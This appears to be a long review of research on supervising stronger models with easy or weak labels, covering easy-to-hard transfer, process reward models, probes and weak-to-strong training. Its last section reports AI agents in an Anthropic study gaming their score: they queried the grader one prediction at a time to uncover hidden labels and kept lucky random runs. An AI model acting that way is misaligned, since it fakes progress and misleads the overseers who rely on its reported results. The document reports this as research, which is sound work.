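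The 20% figure is realistic for specialised questions, since experts get at least 28% of the graduate-level questions in one benchmark wrong. The price ratio has weaker support. Hase and colleagues point out that their MMLU sample has about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but that is weak evidence of what experts charge. If hard labels cost ten times as much as easy ones, the case for easy labels would be much stronger.

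### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

A question that people find hard may be easy for a language model. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, researchers at Brown and Harvard therefore ignored human opinion and estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of models. They used item response theory, a statistical method that testing companies apply to exams such as the SAT. Its simplest version gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, on the same scale:

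P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This is the same logistic function that turns a reward model's scores into a preference. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 12% chance when its ability is two units lower. The researchers collected existing results for 4,354 to 5,870 models per benchmark from a public leaderboard, then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' right and wrong answers.

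When every model answers every question, the one-parameter version ranks questions in the same order as a count of how many models got each one wrong. The researchers tried versions with more parameters, for example to allow for lucky guesses, but these gave strange results. The four-parameter version put questions that no model answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale.

They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty and cut each ranking into ten equal bins. The ranking barely changed when they used only a quarter of the models. It also agreed little with human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. The hardest bin included a 3rd-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, which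 both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got wrong. An 8th-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river was in the easiest bin.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains shrank with distance from the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the scale upwards. On several benchmarks, when the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions was large enough, models did worse than they had with no fine-tuning. Training on the hardest questions could also damage performance on easy ones.

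### Why the two studies disagree

The definition of difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. A model can answer many of the questions that people find hard once a few examples show it what to do. Sorting questions by models' mistakes moves those into the easy bins. The hardest bin then contains mostly material that models don't know or have wrong, and easy examples can't bring out knowledge the models lack.

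The starting models differ too. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which gains a lot from any sensible examples. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used models already trained to follow instructions, which fine-tuning could improve less and damage more. Fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions made all of these models worse, so the researchers had to substitute correct solutions written by language models. Some of the losses at large difficulty gaps may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, but this can't explain all of them, because the losses grew with the gap.

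The baselines also differ. SGR compares easy training with hard training, whereas the Brown and Harvard researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. On ARC they found almost no gain in any bin, including those next to the training bin. This seems to reflect how little fine-tuning helps on ARC more than a failure to generalise. The bins were also small, with about 117 questions each for ARC, so individual results are noisy.

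The OpenAI team that studied weak-to-strong generalization also ran a smaller set of easy-to-hard experiments, and the results depended on how it defined difficulty. When GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions did very well on harder ones. The team warns that GPT-4's ratings may be noisy, which would put some hard questions into the easy set and inflate the result. When the team instead defined difficulty by the smallest model that reliably answered a question, adding harder questions to the training set generally improved accuracy, even when every label was correct and the number of examples stayed the same. Large models trained on easy questions still often did well.

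The chess results were the least encouraging. Lichess, a chess website, rates puzzles by how often human players of different strengths solve them. The team trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300 and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than their training puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, they did about the same as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

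The chess ratings come from people, so human measures of difficulty do not guarantee good transfer. The results probably differ because a college biology question often depends on a fact learned in pretraining, while a hard chess puzzle requires calculating a new position. Training on easy puzzles can show a model that it should look for the best move, but doesn't give it the ability to calculate that move in a hard puzzle.

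The right definition of difficulty depends on the purpose. Human difficulty determines which labels people can provide, so it matters for planning oversight. Model difficulty shows where a model needs help, so it matters more to a developer trying to raise capability. Problems that are hard for both people and models are the hardest case for oversight, and an average over all questions that are hard for people will make them look easier than they are.

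### Step-level evaluators on olympiad problems

Those experiments trained models to answer questions. The more hopeful results in the previous section were about evaluators, but those tests mostly measured how well an evaluator picked among finished solutions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether evaluators can find the exact step where a solution goes wrong, on problems from grade-school to olympiad level.

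Zheng and colleagues' benchmark has 3,400 solutions by 12 language models. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the earliest mistake in each, and at least three had to agree. The annotators hesitated over olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of solutions because too few annotators agreed, so the benchmark may be missing the problems people find hardest.

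The score, called F1, combines an evaluator's accuracy on flawed solutions (a) with its accuracy on correct ones (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

An evaluator that approves everything scores zero, since it catches no mistakes. One that accurately judges 90% of correct solutions but only 30% of flawed ones scores 45%. Most of the results below come from Zheng and colleagues, but those for the later Qwen evaluator come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025).

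| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (later) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini with a prompt | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

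Every evaluator did worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, and some process reward models (PRMs) did much worse. Skywork's evaluator scored higher than the PRM800K one on GSM8K but less than half as high on both olympiad sets. The comparison is a little unfair because Zheng and colleagues set Skywork's threshold for rejecting a step at the value that worked best on GSM8K.

The PRM800K evaluator, trained on human step labels for MATH problems, held up much better. Part of its decline would have happened anyway, since harder problems are harder to judge. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, it fell by 24 points, while GPT-4o, which had no special training for this task, fell by 26, so training on MATH doesn't seem to have made the evaluator unusually fragile.

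Zheng and colleagues suspect that the automatic step labels used to train many other PRMs are at fault. Those labels depend on how often a model reaches the correct final answer, which it can do through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a mistake in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. This is a problem for any method that uses final answers as a stand-in for good reasoning, including verifiable rewards, because a check of the final answer would have approved all of these flawed solutions.

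The later Qwen evaluator narrowed the gap considerably. It trained on roughly 1.5 million examples, while the PRM800K evaluator trained on 264,000, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the gap narrowed because of more examples, better labels or harder training problems. o1-mini, a model built to reason at length, also had strong results, which fits the earlier finding that written checks help evaluators on harder problems.

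More recent benchmarks test other kinds of transfer. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, PRMBench sorts errors into detailed types and MR-Ben covers seven fields, including medicine, biology and code. Most of the survey's benchmarks still concern mathematics, where an expert can usually tell whether a step is right.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

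Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may lead a model to answer from an internal representation of truth, which wouldn't depend on difficulty. If so, the method relies on the model picking up truth rather than some other pattern in the data. Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when another pattern is more prominent.

Their easy-to-hard method was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained it on labeled comparisons of two numbers, then used it to classify much harder statements. The language model did not change, and it could not write out any reasoning before the probe classified a statement.

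In one test, the probe had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. Canavan and colleagues altered one of the two at random. When they added a character who agreed with that solution, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, including ones that use no labels. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the character's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent in the model's activations.

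LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, was harder still. Each statement has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are unrelated. The model was asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the easy-to-hard probe's outputs matched political leaning better than accuracy. The same was true of every other method except some that combined many label-free probes. An evaluator like this could score very well on mathematics but still grade political claims by their leaning instead of their accuracy.

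Another test mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good evaluator would give right solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and value judgements scores in between. Several methods separated right solutions from wrong ones well, but all of them scored the value judgements with nearly as much confidence as the mathematics. A developer who used these scores as rewards would train a model to take political positions the developer hadn't chosen.

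The easy-to-hard probe had one notable success, in a test by Canavan and colleagues on telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, though it was trained only on comparing numbers. Label-free methods did much worse when nearly all their training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe ranked the pair correctly only 67% of the time.

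Probes are a limited form of training that uses little compute, and these experiments used no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned evaluator might do better. But comparing numbers and judging political claims differ mostly in subject, so an evaluation that varies only difficulty would miss failures of this kind. Canavan and colleagues worry that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels.

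### Easy and hard problems in reinforcement learning

EasyRL, the method from *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, seems to show that RL can work when only the easy problems have labels. Its training set had 2,000 labeled problems rated 3.0 to 4.5 on a ten-point difficulty scale for mathematics competitions, and 18,000 unlabeled problems rated 5.0 to 10.0. After RL on the labeled problems, the model attempts each unlabeled problem more than once. If its answers agree, the shared answer becomes the label. If they differ, the model reconsiders some of the problems and leaves the most uncertain ones for a later round, when it may have improved.

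The average scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks separate the contributions:

- 38.5% before training
- 43.3% after RL on the easy labeled problems alone
- 44.3% after RL by a method that uses no labels
- 49.5% after RL with correct labels for all 20,000 problems
- 50.6% after three rounds of EasyRL

Training on easy labels alone gained 4.8 points, about 44% of the 11 points gained with full labeling. The share was almost the same for the 1.5B model, at 45%. The fully labeled run also had ten times as many problems, so these shares don't isolate easy-to-hard transfer. Still, the model needed more than easy samples, since more than half of EasyRL's improvement came after it began labeling hard problems for itself. Training on easy labels alone also did slightly worse than training with no labels.

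EasyRL's 1.1-point lead over full labeling is weak evidence that it performs better. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, and one more correct answer on each would raise the average by about 1.1 points. Using a tenth of the labels would still be a large saving if EasyRL also matches full labeling in other settings.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They asked which problems a developer should choose if the budget allows training on only a tenth of those available. They measured difficulty by how often the model solved each problem before training. On GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth raised the accuracy of three models by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 for the easiest tenth.

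The explanation lies in the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training shifts the policy towards the right ones. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, which is why some developers discard problems their model always solves. For one 4B model, only 3.7% of training steps on the easiest problems had a mix of right and wrong answers, compared with 34.1% on the hardest.

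The same arithmetic also limits how hard the problems can be, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers either. Pikus and colleagues didn't reach that limit, since even the hardest tenth of GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, which are easy by human standards. Their results therefore fit with EasyRL better than the titles suggest. People can label easy problems cheaply, and the most useful of these are the ones the model sometimes gets wrong.

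Choosing problems at random came within 1 to 5 points of choosing the hardest tenth on GSM8K, so the main lesson is to avoid problems that the model has already mastered. With Llama 3.1 8B, which started out weaker, even the easiest tenth gave a gain of 36.5 points, against 40.3 for the hardest. However, Pikus and colleagues needed the correct answers to calculate how often the model succeeded, so their procedure required labels for the whole pool before it could select which tenth to label.

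The evidence that training on hard problems helps on much harder tests is thin. Pikus and colleagues gave a 4B model 15 questions from the AIME competition, with eight attempts at each. It solved five before training and six after training on the hardest tenth of the training problems.

### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Competition problems differ in many ways besides difficulty, and a model may have seen some of them in pretraining. Logic puzzles avoid both issues because researchers can generate new ones and make them harder one feature at a time.

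Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The solver must work out who is who from their statements, and each additional person doubles the number of possibilities. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two or three people, using correct solutions to decide which answers to reward. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 78.4% on puzzles of that size, from 31.0% to 52.6% with four or five people, and from 10.3% to 21.4% with six to eight.

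Easy supervision doubled the success rate on the largest puzzles, but the model still failed nearly four out of five. When the model judged its own answers instead, it solved only 17.5% of those puzzles after one round and about 20% after further rounds. A final round with correct solutions to small puzzles raised this to 30.2%, so correct labels for small puzzles still helped on large ones after the model's own judgements had stopped helping.

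In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied how a model's reasoning changes as problems get harder. They gave a 7B Qwen model a short program and its output and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. After RL, the model solved about 90% of new puzzles of the same kind and more than 80% of puzzles that asked for three to six inputs. Accuracy fell to 6% on the largest change, which was to programs whose outputs differ in length from their inputs.

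On familiar puzzles the model usually worked backwards through the program. On harder ones it often went back to guessing whole inputs one after another until it ran out of space, even though working backwards would have helped. The choice of easy training problems can matter as much as how easy they are. Pang and Wang replaced half the training puzzles with ones that have only a single solution. These were not clearly harder, and they resembled the test puzzles less, but they rewarded working backwards more consistently. The model then used that method nearly twice as often on the harder tests and solved many more of them.

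### Sorting the results

The table sets the main results side by side. The outcomes use different scales, so it is only a rough guide.

| Study | Training | Measure of difficulty | Gap | Result on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Examples in a base model's prompt | School level | High school to college | SGR of 97%, with a wide margin |
| Hase and colleagues | Examples in a base model's prompt | School level | 3rd grade to college | SGR of 57% |
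| OpenAI chess test | Fine-tuning | Human players' results | Below 1300 to above 2000 | No gain |
| *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* | Fine-tuning of instruction-tuned models | Thousands of models' answers | Up to nine bins out of ten | Small gains nearby, losses at a distance |
| Zheng and colleagues | Evaluator with human step labels | Source of the problem | MATH to olympiad | F1 of 62.6 falls to 44.3 |
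| Qi and colleagues | Policy, with correct solutions | Number of people in the puzzle | 2–3 to 6–8 | Accuracy rises from 10% to 21% |
| Pang and Wang | Policy, by RL | Design of the puzzle | Mild to large | Above 80% to 6% |

The difficulty gap between training and test tasks has the most consistent effect on transfer, which weakens as the gap widens. This holds for both policies and evaluators, and under human, model-based and built-in measures of difficulty. These measures can't be converted into one another, so nobody can say whether the step from high school to college problems is wider than the step from puzzles with three islanders to puzzles with eight.

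It is less clear how much the kind of training matters. Evaluators trained on good step labels kept much of their accuracy on olympiad problems, which fits the previous section's finding that judging transfers better than solving. But no experiment here trained a policy and an evaluator on the same easy problems and tested both across the same gap in difficulty.

What a model learned in pretraining may explain more of the pattern than any column in the table. Easy examples worked best on exam questions whose answers a base model had probably learned already. They helped least with chess positions and unfamiliar programs, which a model has to work out afresh. If this is right, easy supervision should work on harder problems as pretraining improves, even if the method stays the same. It would
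 help least on problems whose solutions appear nowhere in the training data, which are also the problems people are least able to label themselves.

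## Can a smaller model's labels train a larger model?

A smaller model's labels can train a larger model, and the larger model often outperforms the smaller one, at least on tasks where experimenters can check the result. How much better it does depends on the task, what it learned in pretraining, and whether the developer can pick out the good labels. Unlike in most of the previous section's experiments, the labels here cover the problems the developer wants the larger model to solve, but many of the labels are wrong.

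### OpenAI's 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues began the current line of research with models from the GPT-4 family that had no post-training. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" teacher in these experiments is a small model from this family, about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was answering questions with two possible answers, converted from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modeling, which meant predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred.

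Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels worked much better on some tasks than on others. On language tasks with a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and GPT-4's performance with correct labels (a PGR of about 0.5). In chess, the PGR fell as the student grew. It could exceed 0.4 when the teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. In reward modeling, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

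The reward-modeling result is the most discouraging for oversight, because RLHF depends on reward models. If people's judgements of superhuman work are as unreliable as a small model's labels for ChatGPT's replies, a reward model trained on those judgements may recover little of the stronger model's capability. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

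Fine-tuning normally penalises the student for departing from the teacher's labels, even when those labels are wrong. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective, called an auxiliary confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even when it contradicts the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The added term made smaller students slightly worse, perhaps because their own predictions were not much better than the teacher's.

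No remedy worked on every kind of task. Using a chain of models, each labeling data for a larger one, helped in chess but did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modeling. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred, raised reward models' PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. When training was also stopped at the best moment, PGR reached 30% to 40%, but finding that moment required correct labels.

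### Why a student can outperform its teacher

A student that copied its teacher exactly would repeat every mistake and have a PGR of zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses two effects to explain why this often doesn't happen. Pseudolabel correction is when the student is more accurate than the labels it trained on, and coverage expansion is when it also does well on examples the teacher did not label.

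Their example of a teacher is a pair of rules for labeling a text's sentiment. Texts containing "incredible" are labeled positive, those containing "horrible" are labeled negative, and the rest get no label. A student that only counts words can learn the two rules perfectly, but then it repeats their mistakes and can only guess about texts with neither word. A student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences by their meaning, is more accurate than the rules on the texts they label and does reasonably well on the rest.

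Suppose a guest complains in a hotel review about an incredible number of cockroaches, and the rules label the review positive. The pretrained model represents it similarly to other complaints about dirty hotels, many of which contain "horrible" and so have correct labels. To match the wrong label, the student would have to treat this review differently from those similar ones or get them wrong too, which would raise its training error, so it is easier for the student to get the review right.

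Lang and colleagues call the property that makes this work expansion, which means that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbours. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, and some further conditions hold, their bound becomes

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate and c measures expansion. When c is above 2/3, the last term is negative, so the student is wrong less often than it disagrees with its teacher.

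They tested this on data like that in the example, estimating c for each of the two classes. In one class, c was about 0.85, the rules were wrong 11% of the time, and the student disagreed with them 12% of the time. The formula then limits the student's error to about 9%. Its actual error was 4%, so it corrected some of the rules' mistakes. In the other class, c was about 0.50 and the formula's limit was 37%, above the rules' error of 33%. The student did slightly worse than the rules there, with an error of 35%.

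*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) extends this work by studying which training examples make correction possible. It points to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can learn. The teacher uses the easy pattern to label such an example correctly, and the student learns to associate the harder pattern with that label.

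Measurements by Burns and colleagues fit the idea that some mistakes are hard to copy. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although training pushed all of them to agree. But when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points.

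More weak labels are not always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a mathematical study of simplified models, finds one regime in which the student beats its teacher only if the number of weak labels falls within a limited range. In another regime, a student above a certain size keeps benefiting from more labels.

Human mistakes may be easier for a larger model to copy than a small model's mistakes. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they get a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. Another reason is that GPT-4's pretraining text probably contained questions similar to some of those in the tests.

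### A tiny labeler in place of human raters

OpenAI's reward-modeling tests measured how often a model agreed with human preferences. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) instead measured the quality of a policy's replies after it was trained on a weak model's preferences. The results were much more encouraging.

One experiment used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless reply. OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, learned to predict the workers' choices from part of this data. It then chose between the replies in the remaining pairs, and student models with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters were trained on its choices by direct preference optimization (DPO). For comparison, other students of the same sizes were trained on the same pairs with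 the workers' choices.

A large, separate reward model scored the students' replies. By this measure, the small model's labels worked about as well as the human ones and sometimes better, even for a student about 100 times the labeler's size. GPT-4 also compared replies from five pairs of students, and it chose the reply from the student trained on the small model's labels close to half the time. With only 100 prompts per pair, that test could miss a difference of several percentage points.

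The labeler, OPT-125M, matched the human choice on only 60.6% of pairs, where guessing would match 50%. In one disagreement, a user asked which vegetables have the most health benefits. The crowd worker chose a reply that asked whether the user meant nutrients, and OPT-125M chose one that recommended kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The separate reward model scored the vegetable list much higher.

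Across all disagreements between the labeler and the human, the labeler's choice had the higher score 44.3% of the time, so human labels contain many errors, even though the human choice scored higher more often. Most disagreements were also between replies with similar scores. The two replies averaged 5.17 and 5.53 when the labeler and the human disagreed, compared with 5.93 and 3.66 when they agreed. Choosing the worse of two similar replies does little harm to the student.

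Another result suggests that label accuracy mattered less in this experiment than it seems. Tao and Li trained a 1.3B student only on pairs where OPT-125M contradicted the human, so every label was wrong by the human standard. The student's average score still rose by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 for a student trained on all of OPT-125M's labels. Before DPO, each student had learned to imitate the replies its labeler preferred, and a base model can learn how an assistant writes even from the worse reply in a pair. If much of the improvement comes from this imitation, a weak labeler's labels can train a student as well as human labels do, even if the labeler is much worse at judging replies.

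The method still needs some human labels to train the labeler. But when human labels covered only a sixteenth of the data, the student came close to one trained with human feedback. At that ratio, a developer could buy about 6,000 human labels instead of 100,000. Training on human labels may explain why OPT-125M sometimes did better as a labeler than GPT-4, which had only a prompt describing the task.

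### Three cheap solutions for the price of one

Small models can also write the worked solutions that a larger model trains on. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares small and large models as sources of these solutions, given the same computing budget.

Generating a token, which is a word or word fragment, takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for each of the model's parameters. If a model with P parameters writes S solutions to each of n problems, with W tokens per solution, then

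computing cost = n × S × W × 2P

If two models write solutions of the same length, equal costs mean that

S(small) / S(large) = P(large) / P(small)

Google's Gemma 2 comes in 9B and 27B sizes, so the smaller model can write three solutions with the compute the larger one uses for one. This estimate is based on parameter counts and doesn't account for differences in how efficiently the models run on particular hardware.

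Bansal and colleagues had both models attempt the MATH problems, with a low budget of three solutions against one and a high budget of 30 against 10. They discarded every solution with the wrong final answer and compared what remained in three ways:

- Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The 9B model's was 11% higher at the low budget and 6% higher at the high one.
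- Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The 9B model's was 86% higher at the low budget and 125% higher at the high one.
- The false-positive rate is the share of solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In a human check of 50 solutions from each model, the 9B model's was 7% higher.

The small model has higher coverage because it makes more attempts. Suppose the large model solves a problem 40% of the time and the small one 25% of the time. Three attempts by the small model have a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of producing at least one success, compared with 40% for the large model's single attempt. With 30 attempts for the small model and 10 for the large one, both are almost certain to succeed, so the small model has almost no advantage in coverage on problems like this one.

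The 27B model learned more from the 9B model's solutions than from its own. Its relative gain in accuracy on MATH was 5.8% at the low budget and 4.3% at the high one, so a score of 40% would rise to about 42%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the gains were 1.2% and 1.5%. Models trained on the small model's data reached right answers through wrong reasoning no more often than the others, so the faulty reasoning in that data did not seem to carry over. But when both models wrote the same number of solutions, the large model's data was better.

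Before filtering, more than 65% of the solutions had wrong final answers, and the experimenters could remove those only because they knew the right answers. Without the known answers, the 27B model's data was slightly better than the 9B model's, both when students trained on every solution and when a language model filtered out the ones it classified as wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a weak teacher can save compute, but not that it can replace correct labels.

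Bansal and colleagues also compared two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google doesn't publish their sizes, so they matched the models by price. In August 2024 a million output tokens cost $0.30 from Flash and $10.50 from Pro, so 35 Flash solutions cost as much as one from Pro. Training the 27B Gemma model on Flash's data raised its accuracy by 10.9% relative to training it on Pro's. With only five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of Pro's cost, the gain was still 5.7%. Here Flash's data stayed ahead even without known answers, so the result depends on which two models a developer compares. Results in programming were also mixed.

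### Filtering out a weak teacher's mistakes

A developer without correct answers needs another way to tell which labels are good. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Those activations can contain signs of a mistake even when the answer looks confident. They then train the student only on the labels with the highest estimated probabilities.

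The small network needs correct labels for its own training, but they can come from different problems than the ones it judges. For general knowledge, it trained on MMLU and then judged answers to other multiple-choice quizzes. For mathematics, it trained on MATH and judged solutions to harder problems. For chess, the training problems and the judged problems came from the same source. The network did much less well when the format changed between training and judging, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

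The table gives the percentage of test questions each model got right. The trained students in each row all had the same number of training examples.

| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, filtered labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
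| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In most rows, students trained on filtered labels scored close to those trained on correct labels, but the OLMo2 student in chess scored 13 points lower. Filtering made the largest difference for OLMo2 on general knowledge. In mathematics, it added less than a percentage point to the student's gain from unfiltered labels.

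Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure gains relative to the student's score before training, as SGR does. For OLMo2 on general knowledge, unfiltered labels produced only 12% of the gain that correct labels did. The PGR for the same run would be 0.83, but the student would have had a PGR of 0.81 without any training, so almost all of the 0.83 came from what the student already knew.

In chess, the 14B Qwen student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones, mainly because of which puzzles the filter kept. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, while the comparison student, trained on correct labels, got a random selection. When the researchers replaced the teacher's moves on the filtered puzzles with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as its 44.1% with the teacher's moves. A developer who had correct labels could therefore get most of the gain by choosing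 puzzles more carefully.

Filtering also improved chains of models. In chess, a chain that began with the 0.6B model and used each student as the next teacher brought the 14B model to 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when the 0.6B model taught it directly. In industry, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B learned partly from a smaller model's output. Filtering requires many unlabeled problems. Since the 0.6B teacher is right about 7% of the time, it has to attempt around 14 puzzles for each correct label, even if the filter never discards a good one.

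### Wrong labels in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also tolerate many wrong labels, but only with some models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. These labels came from the model itself rather than a smaller one, but they were plausible mistakes that the model would repeat and be rewarded for.

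Most models did almost as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as with none wrong. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong, while Llama models got worse once half were wrong. Qwen models also got worse at half wrong on graph problems, which appear less often in pretraining data.

Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to what happens before reinforcement learning. Their Llama models quickly learned to give the rewarded answers, but in mathematics their written reasoning often did not support those answers. In one test with eight training problems, a 3B Llama model nearly reached its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. A 1.5B Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. The Qwen model seems to have improved its reasoning, while the Llama model mostly memorised answers.

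To test this explanation, the researchers gave a 3B Llama base model further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. The model could then learn even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Fine-tuning on the reasoning without the extra pretraining was not enough, so learning from unreliable labels can depend on expensive training beforehand.

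The Qwen results may also overstate how much a model can learn from bad labels, because some Qwen models improve in mathematics even when rewards are random. Training without any correct answers to compare against was much riskier. When models were rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models made lasting gains. Others failed to improve or learned to give the same answer every time.

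### Anthropic's automated search and production test

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and share findings with the others.

The teacher was a 0.5B Qwen model and the student a 4B one. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. One of those methods was unsupervised elicitation, which uses the student's own judgements instead of the teacher's labels. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

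The agents could not see the correct labels directly, but they could submit predictions and receive a PGR as often as they liked. Correct labels therefore guided the search, although the students did not train on them. Some agents exploited this by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. In a mathematics test, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

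The researchers also tried the methods on new datasets, which were a better test of their value, and allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where its score was about double the human-tuned result. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

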